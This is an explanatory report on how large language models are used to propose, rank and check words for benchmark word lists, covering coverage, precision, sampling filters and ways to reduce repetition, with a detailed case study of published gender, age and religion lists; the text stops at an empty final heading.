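# Building Benchmark Word Lists with Large Language Models: Methods, Checks and Risks

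## What a benchmark word list is and where language models come in

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. This report concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which take in text and produce text. Each model receives every item, the scoring rule marks each output right or wrong, and the usual score is accuracy, the proportion of items marked right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US government's standards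 institute, calls such tests a common measurement instrument that is especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

Many benchmarks use a list of words. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) asked small models to define 429 rare English words, such as *recondite* and *gasconade*. *NewTerm* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on words newly added to dictionaries and on old words with a new sense, such as *doctor* meaning to injure a person or animal fatally. *When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, 2026) used pairs of Arabic and Hebrew words that look alike and may or may not mean the same. Tests of social bias need lists of group labels, such as *bride* and *groom*, and often lists of occupations, to check whether a model associates an occupation with one group.

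The choice of words matters because few people care about these 429 words in particular; most want to know about rare English words in general. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the items in the list, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar items. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider margins of error because a different draw of items would have given a different score, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed list without differing significantly on the population. The wider margin accounts for chance in which items were drawn, but it does not correct for a list that leaves out a whole kind of word.

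### What a faulty word does to a score

An invented benchmark shows the effect. Its inclusion rule, the written condition a word must meet to enter the list, is that the word names the young of an animal. The task is to identify that animal. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose exactly ten English words meet the rule: *calf, cub, cygnet, fawn, foal, gosling, kid, lamb, leveret* and *squab*. An expert has drawn up these ten without help from a model, which makes them a reference list.

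A language model now drafts its own list of eight: *calf, cub, fawn, foal, kid, lamb, ewe* and *mare*. Each of the eight is a candidate, a word that someone has proposed but nobody has yet accepted. Six of them belong. Two measures describe the draft:

- Coverage (also called recall) is the share of the words that belong on the list which the list contains: 6 of 10, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of the words on the list which belong there: 6 of 8, or 75%.

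Suppose someone uses the draft unchanged, with an answer key that lists the label, synonyms or definition that counts as correct for each item. The key gives "sheep" for *ewe* and "horse" for *mare*. Model A names the right animal for the six common words and also answers "sheep" and "horse", so it scores 100%. Model B could name the right animal for all ten words on the reference list, but it answers that ewes and mares are adults, so it scores 75%. On the reference list, Model A would score 60% and Model B 100%, so the draft's two wrong words and four missing ones reverse the models' ranking.

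An ambiguous word can lower a model's score when the answer key omits some of the correct answers. Bears, lions and foxes all have cubs. If Model B answers "lion" for *cub* and the key lists only "bear", Model B's score on the draft drops again, to 5 of 8.

Published lists contain faults of all these kinds. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, found *nurse* used as a word for women, *cow* and *bull* in a list for human gender, and a set of religion lists that covered only Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Changing the answer key alone can greatly change the scores. When Singh and colleagues accepted a single synonym per word, their uncompressed models scored between 0.27 and 0.56. When they accepted about seven synonyms or phrases per word, the same models scored between 0.62 and 0.94 on the same words. Even the longer key was too strict.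 A separate model judged that 63.7% of the definitions this key rejected from the eight smallest uncompressed models were correct.

### How a language model produces a list

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. Most settings discard the improbable tokens before the pick, as Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Sampling*, explain; a top-*k* filter, for example, keeps only the *k* most probable. A list comes about in just the same way. The model emits a word, the next word depends on the words already there, and at some point the end of the list becomes the likeliest continuation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, write the probability of a list of *k* words as a product:

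P(e₁, …, eₖ, stop) = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × … × P(eₖ | e₁, …, eₖ₋₁) × P(stop | e₁, …, eₖ)

Every factor also depends on the instructions in the prompt. No factor refers to a reference list of words or measures how many suitable words remain. Unless someone connects the model to a dictionary or a search tool, it generates the list from these probabilities alone. This is why it readily produces *lamb* but may never produce *leveret*, why it can wrongly include *ewe*, which often appears near words that do belong, and why it may end the list long before it is complete.

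One of Chen and colleagues' experiments tests how having to produce a list affects a model's accuracy, separately from recall. They showed models 15 English words and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter", so that the models had nothing to recall. They scored the results with F1, the harmonic mean of coverage and precision (0.67 for the draft of animal words above). Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.77 when it judged the words one by one and 0.48 when it had to list all the words that satisfied the rule. The main error across their tests was omission, which is harder to notice than a wrong inclusion. A reader can see *ewe* in the draft and strike it out, but nothing on the page shows that *leveret* is missing.

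In these runs the models answered without reasoning first, and most of them were small or a generation or more old. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, its gap between judging and listing shrank from 0.26 to 0.01. That improvement depends on the model having a short rule and a given set of words to apply it to one by one. A request for rare English words, or for every word that denotes a Buddhist, provides neither the rule nor the words.

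### Four jobs for a model

Researchers give language models four different jobs in building a list, and a single project may hand them to different models.

A proposer generates candidate words for the list. Singh and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and kept all 429 words it produced. They then confirmed that every word appears in at least one source independent of the model. This check helps assess precision but not coverage, because without a reference list nobody can tell which rare words the proposer missed.

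**Ranking.** A model puts the candidates in order, for instance by how typical they are, so that people can review the top of a long list and drop the rest. Sometimes the ranking is a by-product of generation, as in one option in the method of Görge and colleagues, which keeps the order in which the model generated the words.

A **checker** accepts or rejects candidates or answer keys. Deng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer questions it had written itself, and dropped a question if the new answer did not include the one in the key.

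The answer key for the 429 rare words originally listed one synonym per word, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 expanded it. The entry for *allay*, for example, now accepts *soothe, ease, relieve, reduce, alleviate* and *lessen*. A person compared a random sample of 20 entries with standard definitions and found them all acceptable.

Models also grade the finished test, which is a separate task from building it. In the rare-word study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b graded all 98,409 definitions as a check on the key. Singh and colleagues used models from three different companies as the proposer, key-writer and main grader, so that the key and the grader would not agree simply because they came from the same model. A related concern is self-bias, where a model scores higher on a benchmark because it helped build it.

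### The route through dictionaries, corpora and linguists

Awad and colleagues found candidates the older way, without a proposer. They drew words at random from a corpus (a large collection of text), choosing among those ranked between 10,000 and 40,000 by frequency on the web, and removed any word absent from a set of published word lists. Anyone can repeat their inclusion rule because it requires only the two rank limits and a lookup in those lists.

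Liang and colleagues also needed dictionaries and linguists to build their Arabic–Hebrew benchmark. Arabic and Hebrew share an ancestor, and many of their words resemble each other for different reasons. The words for "rose" are true cognates, with similar forms and the same meaning. The Arabic word for "autumn" closely resembles the Hebrew word for "winter", so the two are false friends. The words for *sushi* look alike because both languages borrowed the word. A tested model has to identify which of these relations holds for a given pair.

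Candidate cognates and false friends came mainly from a comparative lexicon and a bilingual dictionary. Loanwords came from Wiktionary, materials of the Academy of the Hebrew Language and earlier linguistic studies. After removing duplicates and everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the researchers had 1,016 supposed cognates, 446 false friends and 724 loanwords. An annotator with native proficiency and training in linguistics then checked all 2,186 pairs. Cognates had to share at least one core meaning, and false friends had to share none. Loanwords had to come from the same non-Semitic language and keep the same meaning. The annotator rejected pairs containing archaic words, names or words not in common use in both modern languages. In the end 1,858 pairs, or 85%, were kept, so even reputable dictionaries supplied a fair number of candidates that failed these criteria.

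The linguists' own verdicts were also open to dispute. A second annotator judged a random tenth of the pairs and agreed with the first on 85% of the cognates and false friends. The two would have agreed on about 77% by chance, because they accepted 88% and 86% of these pairs. In 22 of the 23 disagreements, one annotator accepted the label and the other thought the opposite label fitted better, so the correct answer itself was in dispute. The published labels follow the first annotator.

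This project used a language model only after the words had been chosen. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an Arabic and a Hebrew example sentence for each pair, 3,716 sentences in all. An annotator read every sentence, left 3,549 unchanged, made small edits to 151 and substantially rewrote 16.

Deng and colleagues instead took their new words from the update logs of the Cambridge, Collins and Oxford dictionaries, so the evidence that a word exists comes from lexicographers. GPT-4 wrote the questions, the right answers and most of the wrong options. Human reviewers kept 1,459 of 1,800 questions, about 81%. The researchers regard this review as optional, because dropping the rejected questions changed the models' scores by only 1.59 points on average and left their ranking unchanged. That is a fair argument for ranking models, but review still matters for testing whether a particular model understands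 a particular word, because reviewers rejected about one question in five.

### Why researchers turn to models, and how often

The most obvious reasons to use a language model are cost and speed. The Arabic–Hebrew list relied on existing lexicons and two linguists fluent in both languages, and few projects can find either. Deng and colleagues wanted a new benchmark every year and considered it too expensive to build each one by hand.

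Some subjects have no good list to start from. Görge and colleagues found that published group-label lists deal mostly with gender and are often short, so they had a model draft lists for gender, age and religion, which people then checked. Even where existing resources are plentiful, they can be unsuitable. Before using Gemini, Singh and colleagues tried lists derived from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and from Datamuse, a word-finding service, and rejected both as "too noisy". They do not report how noisy the lists were, so this is weak evidence that a model does better.

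The review by Bean and colleagues indicates how common the practice had become. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmark articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, the latest from 2024. Most benchmarks drew on several sources, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Source of test items | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Written by hand for the benchmark | 43.3% |
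| Reused from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Human exams and other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Generated with language models | 31.2% |

Only 33.6% of the benchmarks relied on a single source. Builders added synthetic examples to 47.5% of them, though not necessarily with a language model. For 46.2%, builders selected at least some items from a larger set by stated rules, as an inclusion rule does for words. Exact matching against a key was the most common form of scoring. It was used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks and exclusively by 40.7%, so errors in a key directly affect many published scores.

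The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles reached only moderate agreement (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They also cover benchmarks of every kind, mostly sets of questions or tasks, and the review gives no separate figure for those in which a model chose the words.

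## One list built from start to finish

Görge and colleagues documented their word lists in unusual detail. Their paper gives the inclusion rules, a sample prompt, the settings, the word counts for most stages and the finished lists. A reader can trace a list from the first prompt to the last deletion and see where the process went wrong.

These lists measure bias in text data rather than testing a model, so they are not a benchmark. A program counts the words in a collection of text that refer to women and to men (or to three age groups, or to five religions) and compares the totals. The procedure for building them also applies to benchmarks, because many benchmarks need lists of the same kind. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, evaluates fairness by counting gender words in a model's output.

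Görge and colleagues also built a small benchmark that depends on such lists. A model completes openings such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a", 100 times for each of 20 occupations, and a program sorts the 2,000 completions by looking for male and female terms. The program treats the lists as correct, so if the male list contained *manager*, it would count a neutral completion as male.

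### Six inclusion rules

The team wanted words that clearly and unambiguously represent a group, and turned that aim into six rules.

| Rule | What it asks of a word | A word that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Category label | Refers to the group or to one of its members | *fillies* for women, because it names horses |
| Correct language | Has no spelling mistakes or similar errors | *mentleman* for *gentleman* |
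| Unambiguous | Fits only one group within the attribute | *parent*, which fits adults of any age |
| Free of association | Is not a job or trait that people merely link with the group | *peaceful* for Buddhists |
| Simple | Does not join a label to a neutral word | *male developer*, because a program could count the phrase and then *male* again |
| Not a name | Is not a personal name | *Markus*, who need not be Christian |

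Three of the rules draw on *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021), which collected 178 word sets from 18 papers on measuring bias. One set, for domestic work, included *mom* and *mum*, so the stereotype was already in the words used to measure bias.

Whether a word is ambiguous depends on the attribute. *Monk* failed as a word for Buddhists because other religions have monks, but *monk–nun* is on the final gender list.

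For completeness, Görge and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that a list include counterparts (*bride* and *groom*) and both singular and plural forms. They also suggest that a list is long enough when further words no longer change the measurement. The published list for Islam has *muslim* but not *muslims*.

The prompt does not match the rules very well. It defines a category label as a noun, pronoun, adjective or name, but a few lines later it forbids names, using the same example, *Laura*, both times. It does not mention spelling. The prompt also includes sample answers, a technique called few-shot prompting. The six samples for Buddhists are *buddhist, monk, nun, sangha, laywoman* and *layman*, but only *buddhist* is on the final list. A model that followed these samples closely would produce words that the reviewer would reject. Checking the samples against the rules before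 the first run would help avoid this.

### Fifteen runs and a reference list

The procedure has four steps:

1. Prompt the model several times with the rules and the sample answers, then merge the outputs and delete duplicates. Further prompts ask for counterparts and plurals.
2. Count how often each word occurs in a chosen corpus.
3. Remove every word that never occurs there.
4. Take the top *k* words, ranked either by frequency or by the order in which the model produced them, and have a person check them against the rules.

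To choose a proposer, the team gave the gender task to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B, with 15 runs of 300 words for each gender. They measured coverage against 222 male–female pairs from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018). A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and in that paper Zhao, Zhou and colleagues tried to confine the information about gender to a few of those numbers.

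Review under the six rules also removed 51 of the 222 pairs (23%) on the human-made list, including *colts–fillies* and *deer–doe*, and left 171. The cleaned list still contains the obvious misspellings *mentleman*, *adultor* and *godesses*. A model that spells these words correctly cannot match them, so its measured coverage is slightly too low.

| Proposer | Group | Distinct words after 15 runs | Reference words covered (of 171) |
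|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | Female | 589 | 90 (52.6%) |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Male | 426 | 92 (53.8%) |
| GPT-4.1 | Female | 1,154 | 136 (79.5%) |
| GPT-4.1 | Male | 1,358 | 144 (84.2%) |

If all fifteen runs produced the full 300 words, each model generated 4,500 female terms, of which about 26% were distinct for GPT-4.1 and 13% for Llama. Because GPT-4.1 repeated itself less, its list was about twice as long, which explains part of its lead in coverage. A slightly smaller share of its female list matched a reference word, 12% compared with 15% for Llama. These shares don't measure precision, because the reference list lacks many good words.

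Even after 15 runs, GPT-4.1 had missed 35 of the female reference words and 27 of the male ones. The paper gives no coverage figures for single runs, so it does not show whether five runs would have covered nearly as many words. Repetition is only one of several ways to raise coverage. Both models are well over a year old, and a current model might do better.

### What the cut and the review removed

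The team continued with only GPT-4.1. They counted how often its gender words appeared in Small Heap, a corpus of 50 million tokens from web pages, news and Wikipedia, and removed those that never appeared. They took the 300 pairs with the most frequent male words and the 300 with the most frequent female words. Most pairs were in both selections, so merging the two left 324 pairs.

One annotator, a member of the author team, checked the 324 pairs against the rules, kept 142 and removed 182. That is 56% of the pairs, compared with 23% removed from the human-made list. Part of the difference is probably due to the prompt, which asked for at least 300 words in every run, although the cleaned reference list has only 171 pairs. A model that runs out of suitable words before it reaches the minimum has to add unsuitable ones.

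Görge and colleagues conclude that the model saves human effort but that the human check remains essential. The rejection rate supports the need for a human check. They give no timings to show how much effort the model saves, though checking 324 pairs is clearly less work than checking some 2,500 separate words.

Coverage also fell, to 96 of the female reference words (56.1%) and 95 of the male ones (55.6%) in the final list. The list therefore lacks 40 female and 49 male reference words that GPT-4.1 had proposed. Either the frequency steps or the review could have removed them, but the paper gives no coverage figure for the 324 pairs before review, so it is unclear how many each removed.

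In principle the review should have removed few of them, because every word on the reference list had already passed the same rules, so the frequency steps probably removed most. For instance, *enchantress* and *marchioness* are on the reference list but not the final one, and both are rare enough in news and web text to miss a top-300 cut.

Other absences are harder to explain that way. *Host–hostess*, *heir–heiress* and *master–mistress* are missing, while *ballerino–ballerina* and *pageboy–maid* are on the final list. *Host* and *master* are surely more common than *ballerino* or *pageboy*. Either GPT-4.1 never proposed these pairs, or the annotator accepted them on one list and rejected them on the other. With only one annotator, there is no measure of how consistent the decisions were.

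### Why lower coverage may not mean a worse list

The final list has 46 female and 47 male words that the reference list lacks, including everyday ones such as *mum*, *granny* and *sister-in-law*. Görge and colleagues argue that these additions occur more often in Small Heap than the missing reference words, and therefore influence the measured bias more. This is a good argument for a method that counts occurrences, since a list with *mum* and without *enchantress* will come closer to the true total. But it applies only to words that the frequency cut removed. The reference words that GPT-4.1 never proposed were never ranked, and some of them may be common.

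Rare words can also make a measurement worse. Antoniak and Mimno scored from 0 to 1 how clearly a pair of word sets separates the rest of the vocabulary into two ends. A female set with *sister, mother, aunt* and *grandmother* scored 0.909 against its male counterpart. A set with *countrywoman, sororal* and *witches* scored 0.375 against one with *countryman, fraternal* and *wizards*. The last six words are all on the cleaned reference list, so a new list could omit some of them and measure gender better.

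The frequency argument does not carry over to a benchmark in which each word is one item, because a missing *marchioness* then matters as much as a missing *mum*. A frequency cut would do the most damage to a test of rare words, since it would remove the words being tested. Removing words with a count of zero is risky for the same reason if the corpus is small, but with a large corpus it is an easy way to catch invented words.

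### Age and religion

The team had no reference list for age or religion, so they could not measure coverage for either. The only evidence of quality is the share of candidates that the annotator accepted.

They used the same settings, 15 runs of 300 words, and first ranked the results by frequency in part of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. For Christianity, this placed ambiguous words such as *community* at the top and specific ones such as *protestant* lower, because a frequency count covers every use of a word and hardly any uses of *community* refer to Christians. The team therefore switched to the model's own order and took the first 100 words for each group.

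That choice has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. The paper does not explain how the team combined the orders of the 15 separate runs into one. If the team joined the runs end to end, the first run alone, with up to 300 words, could fill most or all of the 100 places, and the other 14 would add very little to what the annotator saw.

| Group | Words kept | A removed word, with the stated reason |
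|---|---|---|
| Young | 83 | *learner* (association) |
| Middle-aged | 19 | *parent* (ambiguous) |
| Old | 81 | *respected* (association) |
| Buddhism | 18 | *monk* (ambiguous) |
| Christianity | 53 | *European* (association) |
| Hinduism | 33 | *chaturvedi* (name) |
| Islam | 75 | *hafiz* (no counterparts, name) |
| Judaism | 38 | *conservative* (association) |

Each group had 100 candidates, so the number kept in a group is also the percentage kept. Across the eight groups, 400 of the 800 candidates (half) were kept.

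Middle age did badly because English has few words for it. Most of what GPT-4.1 proposed applies to adults of many ages. Görge and colleagues point out that even *grandparent* doesn't reliably mean an old person, since some grandparents are 40. More prompting can't produce words that English lacks, so a benchmark builder may have to redefine the group or drop it. The team attributes the differences between religions, including the short list for Buddhism, partly to history and culture, since English has more words for Christians than for Buddhists. That is plausible, but unlike with middle age, GPT-4.1 may also have missed some good words.

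The published lists also contain words that should have been removed. *Chaturvedi*, which the paper gives as an example of a removed name, is still on the Hindu list, along with the surnames *dwivedi* and *trivedi*. The Jewish list has *cohen* and *levi*. The gender list puts the male word first in every pair except *bride–groom* and *brides–grooms*, so a program that takes the first word of each pair as male would label *bride* and *brides* as male.

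Some of the problems come from the rules themselves. The ambiguity rule covers only words that could belong to another group within the same attribute, not words with an unrelated everyday meaning. So the old list includes *ancient*, the young list *primaries* and the middle-aged list *middle*, and a plain word count would count "ancient Rome" as a mention of old people. The middle-aged list also includes *midlevels*. When the team used the lists to swap age groups in real sentences, the simpler of their two methods changed "spoiling our children" to "spoiling our midlevels".

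The annotator also seems to have applied at least one unwritten rule. The stated reason for removing *manageress* from the gender list is that it is archaic, but none of the six rules excludes archaic words, and *grandam*, an archaic word for a grandmother or old woman, is still on the list for the old. Anyone who repeats the review using only the written rules will get a somewhat different list.

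### Whether the length of the list matters

Görge and colleagues measure bias with a demographic representation score, which they adapted from HELM. It compares each group's share of the counted words with an equal share:

DR = ½ × Σ | nᵢ / N − 1 / M |

Here nᵢ is the number of times words for group *i* occur, N is the total for all groups and M is the number of groups. In Small Heap, the male words in the 142 pairs occur 592,243 times and the female words 235,461 times, or 71.6% and 28.4% of the total. Each share is 21.6 points away from 50%, so the score is 0.216. Zero would mean perfect balance. The paper gives the maximum as 1/M, but the formula can reach 1 − 1/M. Its score for three age groups, 0.355, is above 1/3.

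HELM adjusts its counts for the length of each list and this version does not, so a group with 83 words might look larger than one with 19 just because it has more words. To test this, the team cut all three age lists to their 19 most frequent words. The score changed by only 0.0083, and the groups stayed in the same order (young, old, middle-aged). In a second test, they started with each group's most frequent word and added one word per group at a time. For gender, the score changed by less than 0.00001 once the lists reached 30 words. A few very common words evidently account for most of the occurrences, and a much shorter list would have given nearly the same result. The team still prefers long lists because a later stage of their method uses them to find sentences that may contain stereotypes, and it would miss some of those sentences if words were missing from the lists.

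Both tests vary only the number of words taken from the lists the annotator had approved. If *middle* inflates the count for the middle-aged, it does so in the long version and very probably in the short one. The tests also cannot show how a common word missing from every version would have changed the results.

The choice of words can greatly affect the result. Antoniak and Mimno took six published sets of female words and measured how closely each was associated with unpleasantness in embeddings made from book reviews. One set began with *lady, nun, heroine, actress* and *businesswoman*, all of which are also on the reference list. The six sets gave similar results in reviews of romances but widely varying results in reviews of history and biography. A list that gives a stable score on Small Heap may therefore mislead on other corpora.

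Thirty words would also be too few for many benchmarks. In a vocabulary test that counts each word once, a score of 50% on 30 words has a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With 142 words, the margin is about 8 points.

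## Getting models to propose enough candidates

After 15 runs of 300 words, GPT-4.1 had still missed about a fifth of the female reference words, and most of its output was repetition. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, measured this repetition on a simpler task, listing English words that begin with F. They used lists from 106 people, who each produced about 17 words in one minute. They prompted each model 106 times, in separate calls, to play one of those people, and gave it the person's age, education and number of words. Together, the people produced 476 distinct words. In lists of about the same total length, the most varied model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226, and GPT-4.1 produced only 73.

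Newer models did not reliably produce more distinct words. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 110 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro produced 73. More reasoning raised GPT-5.2's count from 139 to 158, but switching on reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 226 to 137. A benchmark builder therefore has to try several models on the actual task.

Asking for short lists probably makes repetition across calls worse. A list of 17 words can end before the common words run out, and the next call then starts with the same ones. GPT-4.1 repeated itself much less when Görge and colleagues asked it for 300 words at a time.

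### Why rare words drop out

Every run of the same prompt draws on the same probabilities. A word with a 1% chance of appearing in a run has a 63% chance of turning up at least once in 100 runs. A word with a 0.1% chance per run has only about a 10% chance. How quickly new runs become useless depends on how steeply the probabilities fall from common words to rare ones. Qiu and colleagues ranked the F words by how often they occurred and fitted a curve:

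f(r) ∝ 1 / r^α

Here f(r) is the frequency of the word at rank r. For people, α was 0.89, which makes the hundredth word about 60 times rarer than the first. For the 11 model configurations with at least 100 distinct words, α ranged from 1.19 to 1.53. At 1.53, the hundredth word is more than 1,000 times rarer than the first.

Training on human preferences may explain part of this. In this stage, people compare outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, one from before this stage and one from after it, continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts. The adjective *nuanced* rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. Juzek and Ward then showed raters pairs of abstracts, and 52.4% of the time the raters chose the one with more of the words that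 the later version overused. Training could amplify even this slight preference into a large effect. The two versions also differ in other ways, and the experiment concerns scientific prose, not lists. But because probabilities sum to one, making some words more likely makes others less likely.

Sampling settings can then remove a rare word altogether. Suppose a model is about to add a word to the list of young animals, and each word is a single token:

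| Next word | Probability | Top-*k*, *k* = 5 | Top-*p*, *p* = 0.8 | Min-*p*, *m* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *lamb* | 60% | stays | stays | stays |
| *kid* | 20% | stays | stays | stays |
| *foal* | 10% | stays | goes | stays |
| *fawn* | 5% | stays | goes | goes |
| *cygnet* | 3% | stays | goes | goes |
| *leveret* | 2% | goes | goes | goes |

Top-*k* keeps the *k* most probable tokens, while top-*p* keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-*p* keeps tokens with at least a fraction *m* of the top token's probability, which here means at least 6%. Without a filter, *leveret* would have an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws from these probabilities, but with any of the three filters it would never appear.

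Temperature, another common setting, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. A temperature of 0.7 makes *lamb* about 129 times as likely as *leveret*, up from 30 times. A long list partly offsets both effects, because once *lamb* and *kid* are on it, the model is less likely to repeat them, so the remaining words become more probable.

Awad and colleagues measured how often the filters remove words that a human writer used. They took 100 words of medium rarity, such as *folly*, *jug* and *bleak*, and found ten passages for each in books published before 1919. They gave a model the 256 tokens before the word and checked whether the filters would keep every token of the word. The Word Coverage Score is the share of the 1,000 word–passage pairs in which the filters keep the word. Under default or recommended settings, it ranged from 0.059 to 0.230 across six open models.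 Between 22% and 57% of the words were removed in all ten of their passages.

These figures do not predict how many words will be missing from a list. At a given point in a novel, *jug* is only one of many possible continuations, whereas a request for names of containers makes it far more probable. The study also tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. It does show that a model can have learned a word and still be unable to produce it in a given context.

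Builders who can change a model's sampling settings have good reason to loosen them. Looser settings let in more nonsense, but this matters less for a list of candidates than for ordinary prose, because the candidates will be checked anyway. Looser settings alone are unlikely to be enough, however. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that a higher temperature did little to widen the range of answers.

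### Asking for words not already on the list

Kirsten and colleagues also compared ways of asking for candidates. They gave ten models prompts such as a request for a short story about a well-known chemist, and counted the distinct, valid people the models wrote about. Ten separate calls with the same prompt produced between 1.9 and 4 names on average, depending on the model. They then tried three alternatives, each limited to ten responses. Excluding a list of the names already used added a median of 85 names in total across the prompts. Asking for someone else in the same conversation added 83, and asking for several people at once added 51.

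Even with an exclusion list, the model added no new valid name in 22% of rounds, mostly because it repeated a name from the list. One older model, Qwen 2.5, gave invalid names 71% of the time. A program therefore has to enforce the exclusions, and someone has to check the new candidates more strictly as the obvious ones run out.

The same idea works on a larger scale in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (Parsa and Rezaei, 2026), which asked a model to list possible faults in ten papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The reference list was the 178 distinct issues that human reviewers had raised with those papers. With independent sampling, DeepSeek V4 Flash produced 512 candidate criticisms per paper and covered 80 of the issues. Only 656 of its 5,120 candidates (13%) were distinct.

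The alternative was to deduplicate and refill. The system compared each new criticism with those already accepted, rejected near-repeats, gave the model a short list of points to avoid and continued until it had 512 distinct criticisms per paper. These covered 140 of the 178 issues. Collecting all 5,120 distinct criticisms took 16,143 raw ones and 5.2 times as many tokens as independent sampling.

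| Strategy | Coverage, weighted by seriousness | Requests | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 49.5% | 525 | 18.7 million |
| Deduplicate and refill, with early stopping | 66.0% | 236 | 7.5 million |
| Deduplicate and refill to 512 per paper | 84.9% | 1,905 | 96.6 million |

The middle row matters most to a builder on a small budget. Parsa and Rezaei also tried stopping after two rounds that produced few new points, which still covered more than independent sampling with less than half the tokens. Most of the tokens are used near the end, as repeats become more common. If a fraction *p* of candidates are new, each addition takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so two when half are new and ten when one in ten is. Going from 256 to 512 criticisms per paper used 55.6 million tokens, and the last 128 per paper added only nine issues.

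The strategies also differed in settings other than deduplication, so deduplication may not account for the whole gain. The counts also depend on a model's judgement of whether two criticisms make the same point, and models disagreed badly about that. Among 45,568 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol found 660 matches and DeepSeek V4 Flash found eight. Word lists largely avoid this problem because a program can compare spellings directly. Only inflected forms and spelling variants need more thought, so deduplication should take much less computation for words than it did for criticisms.

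### Personas and reworded prompts

Another common remedy is to have the model answer as different people. Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked three models to name animals while playing people with 30 different occupations, at eight temperatures. Overall, the animals on each model's lists were closer together in meaning than those on lists from 82 people. The personas did not bring the models up to human variety, and the study cannot show whether they helped at all because it had no condition without them.

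In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain prompt and five other wordings, one of which cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the responses more varied than the plain prompt did by most numerical measures of the text, but the number of different ideas hardly changed. The effective number of ideas, which counts a rare idea as less than a whole one, rose from 3.34 with the plain prompt to 3.99 with the poet persona, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

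In the peer-review study, fixed quotas for narrowly defined personas raised the share of criticisms rejected as duplicates from 37.1% to 74.5%. A persona changes the style of an answer more easily than it changes which words the model proposes. Listing the words already found in the prompt addresses repetition directly, and the evidence for it is much stronger.

### What a second model adds

A second model may not fill many of the gaps left by the first. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn that combining models may not bring real diversity. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the responses' embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. Responses from one model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.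 When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the responses appeared to form two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed in September 2026 that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Two responses to the same request share a topic, a length and a style, so their similarity score is about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence in the models' responses, but neither team compared the models with people.

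The reanalysis also revises the finding about time metaphors. Of the responses from 43 of the original models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The rest of the variety came from many rare comparisons. This is more useful to a list builder than two clusters would be, because a procedure that rejects every river metaphor after the first can collect the rare ones.

The F-word experiment gives more direct evidence about vocabulary. Qiu and colleagues built 1,000 mixed groups, each with 106 lists drawn at random from different models. The groups averaged 179 distinct words, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced alone. On average, 74% of the smaller vocabulary in any pair of models also appeared in the larger one, rising to 90% among Anthropic's models. Qiu and colleagues conclude that mixing models adds little variety. But 19 of the 21 individual configurations produced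 fewer than 179 words, so mixing is a reasonable precaution when a builder does not know which model is the most varied. Because the experiment held the number of lists constant, it does not show how many words a builder would gain by adding a second model's lists to the first's.

Parsa and Rezaei combined criticisms from two models on 93 papers, with 32 criticisms per paper from each model. GPT-5.6 Sol covered 38.7% of the issues reviewers raised, DeepSeek V4 Flash covered 42.3%, and together they covered 53.5%. If the models had missed issues independently, they would have covered about 65% together. The combined set was also twice as large, so 32 more criticisms from either model alone would have produced some of the gain. A second model, preferably from another company, is worth having, but it cannot replace the exclusion list.

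### Estimating how many words are missing

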